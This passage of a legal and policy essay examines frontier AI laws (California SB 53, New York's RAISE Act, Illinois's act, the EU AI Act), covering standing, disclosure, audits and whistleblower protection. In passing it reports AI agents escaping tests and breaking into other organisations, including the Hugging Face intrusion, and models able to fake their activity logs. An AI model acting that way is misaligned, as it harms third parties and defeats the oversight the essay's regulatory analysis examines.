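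*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made such claims harder. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court allowed only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses to seek damages for the false label, because no one outside the company had seen the label in the others' files. Many class members also complained that TransUnion had sent them legally required information in the wrong format. The Court rejected this claim for everyone except the lead plaintiff, Sergio Ramirez, because the others had not shown that the format had harmed them. The Court left *Akins* in place for laws that entitle the whole public to information.

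A plaintiff would have the best case under *Akins* if a developer failed to publish a safety framework, because the frontier laws require developers to publish frameworks to everyone. She would still need a statute that allowed her to sue, and she would be wise to show how she would have used the document. The argument fails for incident reports because SB 53 exempts them from the public-records law and so does not entitle an outsider to see them.

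These limits come from Article III of the US Constitution, which does not bind state courts. In a California court, the main obstacle would be SB 53 itself, which allows no private lawsuits for noncompliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California could remove that obstacle by amending the act.

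### A guardian for those who cannot speak

Future people could not use a right to sue even if they had one. The law professor Christopher Stone addressed a similar problem in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), which proposed giving legal rights to forests, rivers and other natural objects. At the time, the Sierra Club was suing to stop Disney from building a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Supreme Court rejected the suit in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972) because the club had not claimed that its members used the valley. In his dissent, Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone and argued that the valley itself should be able to sue.

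Stone's model was the guardian a court appoints for an adult who can no longer manage his own affairs. A group that believed a river was in danger could apply to become its guardian, then monitor pollution and sue in the river's name. The court would count the damage to the river itself, not only the losses of people who fished in it, and any compensation would go towards restoring the river.

Suppose New York appointed a guardian for future people and let her enforce the RAISE Act as it stands. She could ask a court to order a large developer to produce a missing framework, a missing risk summary or an overdue incident report. If those documents then described a serious danger to the people she represented, she could only hold the developer to the promises in its framework, and the developer could change those promises.

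The environmental cases support this. A guardian for the mule deer in *Robertson v. Methow Valley* could have demanded a fuller discussion of how to protect the herd, but the Forest Service could still have approved the resort. The snail darter had no guardian and no rights of its own, but a law student named Hiram Hill and his fellow plaintiffs stopped the dam on its behalf. They could because the Endangered Species Act prohibited the harm and let private citizens enforce the prohibition.

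In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and those to come. Because the court recognised a constitutional right to "a balanced and healthful ecology", the children could ask it to cancel the licences, not just to require more study. Stone also saw the need for substantive rights, and argued for them separately from standing, which he treated as one part of his proposal.

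A guardian with only procedural rights could still be of some use. She could bring a danger to public attention or build a record for someone with a stronger claim. A developer that has to answer her questions may also reconsider its decisions. Whether these rights change what developers do is an empirical question.

It is also hard to know what a guardian should want. Stone thought the needs of natural objects were often plain, as when a lawn needs water. Future people clearly have an interest in avoiding an engineered pandemic, but they would also benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover, so their guardian could not oppose every risky release. She would have to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. With a substantive standard, a legislature would settle at least part of that question in advance instead of leaving it to one appointed person.

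### Protection without a right-holder

Perhaps none of these people need rights or guardians, because a regulator can protect them. Federal food law, for example, bans the sale of contaminated food, and the Food and Drug Administration can act before anyone falls ill. The ban protects tourists, infants and people who will be born next year, even though private citizens cannot sue to enforce it.

This is a strong reply to the view that an interest without a right-holder has no protection. The Hugging Face case also gives it some support. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the state's general law on unfair competition and public nuisance, and that OpenAI says the case singles it out over an industry-wide problem. The attorney general's complaint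 cites the intrusion into Australian government websites even though he represents the people of California.

The Food and Drug Administration can enforce a substantive ban, but SB 53 gives California's officials no similar ban to enforce. The Office of Emergency Services can review incident reports and pass them on, but the act does not let it order a developer to make a model or a test safer. The attorney general can seek penalties only for the failures that the act lists, and a harm outside the act's definitions may involve none of those failures.

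A regulator may also choose not to act, and outsiders can rarely force it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had never approved for that use. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals unless Congress has limited the agency's discretion.

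Legislatures can limit that discretion by specifying when a regulator must act. SB 53 does this to a small extent by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers send. If Hugging Face had filed its own report, the office would not have been required to review it.

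## Disclosure and reporting: how they are meant to change conduct

Most duties in the frontier AI laws require developers to supply information to the public or to an official. These duties reduce risk only if they lead developers to take more care, either because someone uses the information or because developers expect that someone will.

### From a recorded fact to a safer model

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen policies that require organisations to publish facts about their products or practices. They described a cycle in which an organisation discloses a fact, users such as customers or investors take it in and change what they do, and the organisation notices and changes its conduct. Before any of this can happen, someone has to discover the fact and write it down.

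Consider again the developer whose testers got around a new model's filters in two days. For a duty to publish to make that model safer, five things would have to happen:

1. The testers record the result.
2. The developer includes it in its published summary.
3. Someone with power over the developer, such as the head of security at a bank that buys its services, reads the summary and understands how weak the filters are.
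4. The bank refuses to renew its contract until the filters improve.
5. The developer strengthens the filters.

Disclosure can fail to change conduct if a company prefers not to know about its safety problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". A duty to publish test results can make this worse, because a developer can avoid publishing bad results by not running the tests.

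Disclosure can fail to achieve its aim even when every step in the chain occurs. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. A label that leads shoppers to buy biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat changes behaviour without reducing heart disease. Similarly, the bank might move to a developer whose filters were no better but whose summary was vaguer.

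Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it helps them get something they want, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 failed because a higher alert level left most people unsure what to do.

Publication and confidential reporting rely on different people to influence a developer. A published fact can lead customers to cancel, investors to sell, journalists to embarrass the company or engineers to resign, and legislators do not have to predict which of them will act. A confidential report reaches one office and perhaps a few others in government, and if none of them can or will act, the report puts no outside pressure on the developer. However, confidentiality lets a developer tell officials things that would be dangerous to publish, such as exactly how its testers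 defeated the filters.

### Mines and workplaces

In April 2010, an accident at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. It requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. Most must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. This information was already public. The federal mine-safety agency had posted its findings online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection, but few people visited the website.

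Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, could therefore measure the effect of putting known facts where investors would see them. They compared mines belonging to the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC, before and after the change. In the affected companies' mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity also fell in the affected coal mines, at a cost of about 0.9 percent of revenue.

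Public anger after the disaster probably does not explain the difference, because the two groups had followed similar trends over the previous decade and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. At least some of the pressure seems to have come from investors. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41 percent around a notice of imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially socially responsible funds.

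The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace-safety rules, used publicity more directly. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than one percent of workplaces a year. In 2009, OSHA began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff ($40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compares inspections with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. The violations in the two groups should have been about equally severe, so any later difference between the groups probably came from the press releases.

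After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, others within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of Johnson's study. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. That figure is less certain than the direction of the effect, since Johnson's 2017 draft, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, put it at 40 or more.

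The draft found the improvement only in areas with strong unions, though workplaces there improved whether or not their own staff belonged to a union. Employers apparently feared what their workers would do with the news.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurant grades long served as the model of good disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display in their windows, showing a hygiene grade of A, B or C. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that the cards raised inspection scores, made customers more sensitive to hygiene and reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 percent. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003, according to Fung, Graham and Weil's Transparency Policy Project.

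Jin and Leslie estimated the grades' effect on health by comparing the change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles with the change in the rest of California. As a second comparison, they used other digestive illnesses, which the grades should not have affected. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reproduced the result, then extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer records showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that admissions then fell across the region as the outbreak faded. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent effect.

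Jin and Leslie defended their conclusion in a 2019 reply but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. That comparison best accounts for the outbreak, so the health benefit now looks doubtful. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, on inspection scores and customers.

Restaurants with higher hygiene scores are not always cleaner. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York, a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be at later inspections, and grading led to no detectable fall in illness. Grading also drew inspectors there away from more serious hazards, because they had to spend time resolving disputes over grades.

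### Toxic releases and slavery statements

In 1986, Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and the government published the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies with the largest falls later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

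But the factories estimated their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the readings, so some of the reported improvement may not have occurred.

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires less. Companies with a yearly turnover of £36 million or more must publish a statement describing what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. A company that has done nothing can comply by saying so. The act sets no fine for failing to publish, and an independent review for the government in 2019 estimated that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all.

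In most of these cases, disclosure was added to a substantive rule:

| Disclosure | Who established the facts | Substantive rule behind it | Evidence of safer conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine citations | Government inspectors | Federal mine-safety standards | Good |
| Workplace press releases | Government inspectors | Federal workplace standards | Good where unions are strong |
| Restaurant grades | Local health inspectors | Hygiene codes | Disputed |
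| Toxic releases | The factories | Limits on only some of the chemicals | Mixed |
| Slavery statements | The companies | A ban on slavery, but no general duty to prevent it at suppliers | Weak |

The first two rows have the best evidence, and in both cases the published fact was that an inspector had found a violation. Without a safety rule, there would have been no violation to publish. The rule also made the news easier to understand. A fund manager who knows nothing about methane can see that a mine with forty serious citations is worse than one with four, and a worker can use a press release to show that the employer broke a law.

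The Toxics Release Inventory is the best evidence that disclosure can change conduct even when few substantive rules limit that conduct. Before 1990, federal regulators had set national limits under the Clean Air Act for only seven hazardous air pollutants, while the inventory covered more than 300 chemicals. Congress ordered much wider limits that year, which makes it hard to credit later reductions to disclosure alone. Even so, the inventory listed how many pounds of each chemical each factory released, so outsiders could compare releases from year to year.

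### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that the whole approach rests on a mistaken idea of how people make decisions. Most borrowers and patients do not want to study mortgage or consent forms. Many who try cannot understand them, and people have dozens of other forms to read. Legislators keep adding forms because disclosure costs the government little, provokes little opposition and lets them show that they have acted. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also warned that a disclosure law can take the place of a rule that would have protected people better.

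Ho notes that they made an exception for short, simple ratings and gave restaurant grades as the leading example. The later doubts about those grades therefore strengthen their case.

The best reply is that disclosure can work even if almost nobody reads it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were mainly concerned with ordinary people making choices for themselves. Few miners are likely to read their employer's SEC filings, yet injuries fell, apparently in part because investors and fund managers paid attention. One careful reader is enough if that reader can penalize the firm. Most consumer forms have no such reader, so this reply does not justify them.

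The effect of disclosure should be judged against what would have happened without it, which the studies of mines and workplaces tried to estimate. Stanford Law School's argument against SB 53 that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not solved obesity is less convincing because it does not make this comparison. Substantive banking rules did not prevent the crash either.

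### Readers of frontier AI reports

California's law followed advice from experts Governor Newsom had asked for help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended more public disclosure, along with independent evaluation and whistleblower protection, an approach it described as "trust but verify".

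The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, measured how much developers published shortly before SB 53 took effect. It scores companies on 100 indicators in areas such as training data, computing power and model use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though tougher indicators and the addition of new companies may explain some of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

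The leading frontier developers scored in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suggested that companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, reputation puts some pressure on developers, but it is limited. The index also measures openness rather than safety. IBM's models are far smaller than those of the leading developers, so readers can learn little about catastrophic risk from its high score.

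Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models, and what effects that use had. SB 53 does little to close these gaps.

Unlike a mine's citations, the risk summaries that SB 53 does require come from the developer, which chooses the tests, runs them or hires someone to run them, sets the threshold for concern and writes the summary. If one company reports that its model stayed below "Level 3" and another that its model required "High" safeguards, a reader cannot tell which model is more dangerous without studying both frameworks, and perhaps not even then. The machine-readable format that Illinois requires will make summaries easier to collect but will not put them on a common scale.

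A published summary may omit the details a reader most needs to check it. To judge a filter's strength, a reader needs to know which attacks the testers tried and which succeeded, but a developer may redact this information for cybersecurity or public safety. Redaction is often sensible because a full account could help an attacker. However, it makes publication least effective for some of the most dangerous findings, and outsiders have little way to tell whether a redaction was necessary or just suited the developer.

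Some readers of these disclosures could put pressure on a developer. A large business customer can demand better safeguards, and has good reason to if its own data is at risk. It has less reason to care whether the model helps someone attack a hospital in another state. Investors care about such an attack if they expect it to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost sales. They can sell shares in a listed company such as Alphabet or Meta, but a privately held developer has no daily share price that bad news could lower.

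A developer's own staff may be the closest equivalent to the unions in Johnson's study. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other work, so a company has reason to worry about losing them. But many already know more than the published reports contain. The danger they would be objecting to also falls mostly on other people, whereas in Johnson's study the workers who might act on the news were themselves at risk.

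The people most at risk from a frontier model can do very little with a report. A patient cannot avoid a model that someone else uses to attack her hospital, the way a diner can avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade. Workers who handle dangerous chemicals are in a similar position. Federal rules have entitled them to information about those chemicals since 1983, but Fung and colleagues found that the information had little impact, partly because many workers could not easily change jobs or persuade managers to use something else. One study they cite found that workers understood only about 60 percent of what the safety sheets said. The patient can write to her legislator or support a campaign, which may help change the law but will not stop a model from being released the following week.

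The break-in at Hugging Face shows that publicity can have consequences. An outside investigation, a legislative hearing and the attorney general's lawsuit all followed the company's announcement. But SB 53's reporting rules did not start any of this. The information came out only because the victim noticed the intrusion and chose to disclose it.

### Reports that only officials see

Confidential reports avoid several of these problems. An official can read what the public should not see, ask for more information and compare developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body would need to make good use of such reports: secure systems, enough technical skill to understand them, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to act impartially.

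California's Office of Emergency Services has no authority to act on the reports it receives. If a report reveals a dangerous model but no breach of SB 53, the act gives nobody else a way to respond either. The European AI Office is better placed to respond, at least on paper, because it receives fuller reports and the European Commission can act on them.

The public will learn little from the state reports. The anonymised yearly accounts might help legislators by showing that accidents are becoming more common, but customers will not be able to use them to identify which developers to avoid. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, named individual employers in their local newspapers and described what inspectors had found at their workplaces.

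Reports can also make models safer without putting pressure on anyone. If one developer reports that its models can fake their activity logs, other developers could check their own monitoring before they have an accident. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about risks, incidents and safeguards with every developer that contributes reports of its own. The reports would include near misses, in which no harm resulted. Commercially sensitive details of how companies build their models would go only to the government. The three state laws do not set up such an exchange.

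### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny when a law dictates what someone must say, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Commercial disclosure requirements often face a less demanding test. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the services on offer, provided the requirement was reasonable and not unduly burdensome.

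The Dodd-Frank Act contains one disclosure requirement that remains in force and another that a court partly struck down. Mine owners must still report their safety citations, which record what an inspector found. The Act also covers minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the SEC's rules on these minerals made some companies declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that requiring this declaration violated the First Amendment, because it made companies link their own products to a war.

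Two cases from 2024 matter more for SB 53 because they came from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court reasoned that this requirement made companies give opinions on a contested subject. Businesses had to give the assessments only to the attorney general, on request, but this confidentiality did not change the result. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

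A developer could argue that a summary of catastrophic risk is also an opinion on a contested subject. A model's release date and the date of an accident are facts, but whether a model could "materially contribute" to a biological attack is a judgement on which experts disagree. California would have a good answer, because the summary concerns the company's own product rather than the merits of what other people say online, and much of it reports test results. The state would also have little trouble showing that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. Most of SB 53's disclosures would probably survive a challenge, though the risk summaries are more vulnerable than the rest.

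Legislators often choose disclosure because it seems milder than a ban, but the First Amendment can make a disclosure rule harder to defend. A rule requiring mines to ventilate their tunnels governs conduct, so it raises no serious question of compelled speech. The same may be true of many substantive duties on AI developers, such as a requirement to keep models being tested off the open internet.

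## Inspection, audits and whistleblowers

A developer decides what goes into its published risk summaries and its reports to officials. Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers can give outsiders a view of the facts behind those documents. What an outsider can then do about a danger varies widely:

| Tool | Who looks | What they can see | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | A private auditor whom the developer hires | Internal records, including full versions of redacted documents | Whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and reports |
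| EU request for information | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents and answers from the developer | Whether to investigate further |
| EU model evaluation | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model itself | Whether to require mitigation, or to restrict or recall the model |
| Whistleblowing | An employee, who then tells an official or a superior | Whatever the employee knows | Nothing beyond the powers that the official or superior already has |

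Shareholders can also inspect some company records, but that right comes from corporate law.

### The Illinois audit

The yearly audit duty in Illinois starts on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before the duty applies to it.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Few firms might qualify at first. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), traditional auditors might not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers might lack audit experience or the necessary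 independence.

An auditor whose fee is fixed may still worry about losing next year's contract. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors randomly, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Illinois does not require random assignment, payment from a central fund or rechecks.

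The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These limits protect material that could help a competitor or an attacker, but they also make the findings harder to check later. The act does not mention access to the models themselves, so an auditor who wanted to run her own tests would have to argue that she needed those tests to judge compliance.

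The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance procedures. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they had, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

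The developer then has 30 days to post the report online, with its redactions and a summary. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general receive the same redacted version. The developer can black out the same kinds of material as in its other published documents. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep the redactions, so the state may never read the auditor's most sensitive findings. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so a court might order the developer to produce it in a later lawsuit.

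The audit is procedural, so the auditor checks the developer's conduct against the act's rules and the developer's own framework, and does not have to judge whether a model is safe. Take the developer whose testers got around a new model's filters in two days. If its framework requires filters that withstand a month of attack and it releases the model anyway, the auditor must report a material deviation. If the framework requires only "appropriate" filters, the auditor has little to measure the release against. If the developer weakened the requirement before the release and published the change on time, the auditor could truthfully report full compliance.

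The audit comes closer to assessing safety when it covers a developer's statements about risk. The auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the framework rules, and that section also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To decide whether a risk summary is misleading, an auditor would need to look at the tests behind it. She could expose a developer that had described a dangerous model as safe, but would have nothing to report if the developer described the danger honestly and released the model, as long as its framework allowed the release.

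A bad report has no automatic consequence. The auditor cannot delay a release, and since audits are yearly, a model may have been on the market for months before she examines the decision to release it. But the attorney general could seek a penalty, using her report as evidence that the developer broke its own framework.

### Auditors and verifiers outside Illinois

California was almost the first to require independent audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

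Two other California bills concern the people who would do the checking. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. It would also limit their conflicts of interest and let the public report their misconduct, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

The more ambitious early version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models whose risks they considered acceptably controlled. A certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. These verifiers would have judged safety itself, using standards the developer had not written. However, certification would have been voluntary, and verifiers could have competed for customers by demanding less of them. People injured by a certified model would also have found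 it harder to win in court.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could end its audits or ignore the results without breaching any legal duty under the accord.

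### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can examine a model and then restrict it, which no Illinois auditor can do. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Commission would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can demand access to the source code or to the model through a technical interface, and it can appoint independent experts to help. Its findings can then support an order under Article 93.

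By early December 2026, the European Commission had publicly confirmed using only its power to request information. In the year before enforcement began, it held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some of these requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

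The Commission's public statements have been much tougher. On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, went further, saying that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported. The AI Act contains no such general ban, so the Commission would have to keep such systems off the market one model at a time.

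In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the episodes in which their models broke into other organisations. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies but might wait until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

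Any case about these incidents would have to settle whether the Act covers models that a developer is still testing. The Act has exemptions for research, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The companies may well contest this broad reading. If they won, the Commission would have little power over an unreleased model, however much damage it did during a test.

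The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before enforcement began, describes the unit overseeing the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

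### What a whistleblower may report

An employee may know about a danger long before an inspector asks for documents. SB 53 gives special whistleblower protection only to "covered employees", the staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. According to Paul Hastings' *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, they may report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true. SB 53 also exempts their reports from the state's public-records law, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

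As METR points out, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of SB 53, or of any other state or federal statute, to the government or a suitable superior. But only covered employees have SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken.

Suppose a product engineer and a safety tester both object to releasing the model with the weak filters. If the release breaks the developer's framework, both can report it, because failing to follow the framework violates SB 53. If the framework allows the release, SB 53 protects only the tester, and only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk. It does not protect her report if she expects the model to injure only ten people.

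In California, most workers can report a broken rule more safely than a danger that breaks no law. The gap is much smaller in Illinois and New York. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor, in good faith, about a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. New York has a similar general law.

| | Broken rule | Lawful danger of a catastrophe | Lawful danger to a few people |
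|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any employee | Only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Not under SB 53 |
| New York and Illinois | Any employee | Any employee | Any employee, if the danger is substantial and specific |

Even Illinois protects reports of broken rules slightly more than reports of lawful dangers. SB 315 amended the Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the frontier act, without specifying who must receive it. METR suggests that this may include disclosures to the press. The protection for reporting a lawful danger does not cover disclosures to the press.

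In all three states, whistleblower protection is weakest for warnings about harm to other companies. An OpenAI engineer who worried in June 2026 that test agents might steal another company's data could have struggled to identify a violation of the frontier acts or a danger to public health or safety. She might have relied on another law, such as one against computer intrusion, but only if she knew that it applied.

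A developer's public statements can also create a reportable violation when the underlying danger is lawful. If a developer publicly claims that its filters are strong after its testers have defeated them, the claim may be misleading under SB 53, and any employee in California can report it. Staff therefore have fewer violations to report when a developer says less in public.

### The late amendments to SB 53

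Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, corporate officers and board members. Amendments between September 2 and 5, 2025 narrowed the protection to employees in safety roles, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Governor Newsom's expert advisory panel had recommended covering all workers, including contractors. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and advisers.

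Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more might use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to limit where workers can take their concerns, but a weaker reason to exclude contractors from confidential channels, since a contractor who writes to the attorney general does not publish anything.

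Under SB 53, a worker needs reasonable cause to believe that a danger is great enough, not proof of it. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy overstated this requirement when she objected that a worker would need "a crystal ball" to show it. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, because the act defines such a risk as foreseeable. The San Francisco Public Press also goes too far in a table that shows SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs. Critics are right that the act leaves out most of the workforce.

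Luskin (2025) criticizes SB 53 in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to inform staff of their rights. A large developer must give covered employees who use its anonymous internal channel monthly updates on any investigation, and must normally share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. A warning can therefore reach the board without passing through the managers who want to release the model. SB 53 still lets the board ignore the warning unless the company's framework requires a response.

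### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some automated tools to screen applicants to obtain a yearly independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law sets no maximum level of bias, so an employer could publish an audit showing that its software favoured men two to one and still comply, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

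For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does so. So an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law, decided that it did not apply or uses no such software.

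The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the responsible city department received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

Frontier developers could not avoid an audit so easily, because there are only a handful of them and the Illinois law applies to any company above fixed thresholds for computing power and revenue. The comptroller's findings are more troubling for the frontier laws, because officials missed most of the possible violations even though the evidence was published. An Illinois official with a redacted audit of a frontier developer would find violations harder to detect.

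### Planning to pollute less

Mandatory planning has a better record in pollution control. By the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to study how they used toxic chemicals and write plans for using or releasing less. Massachusetts required a qualified planner to certify each plan but did not require the factory to carry it out.

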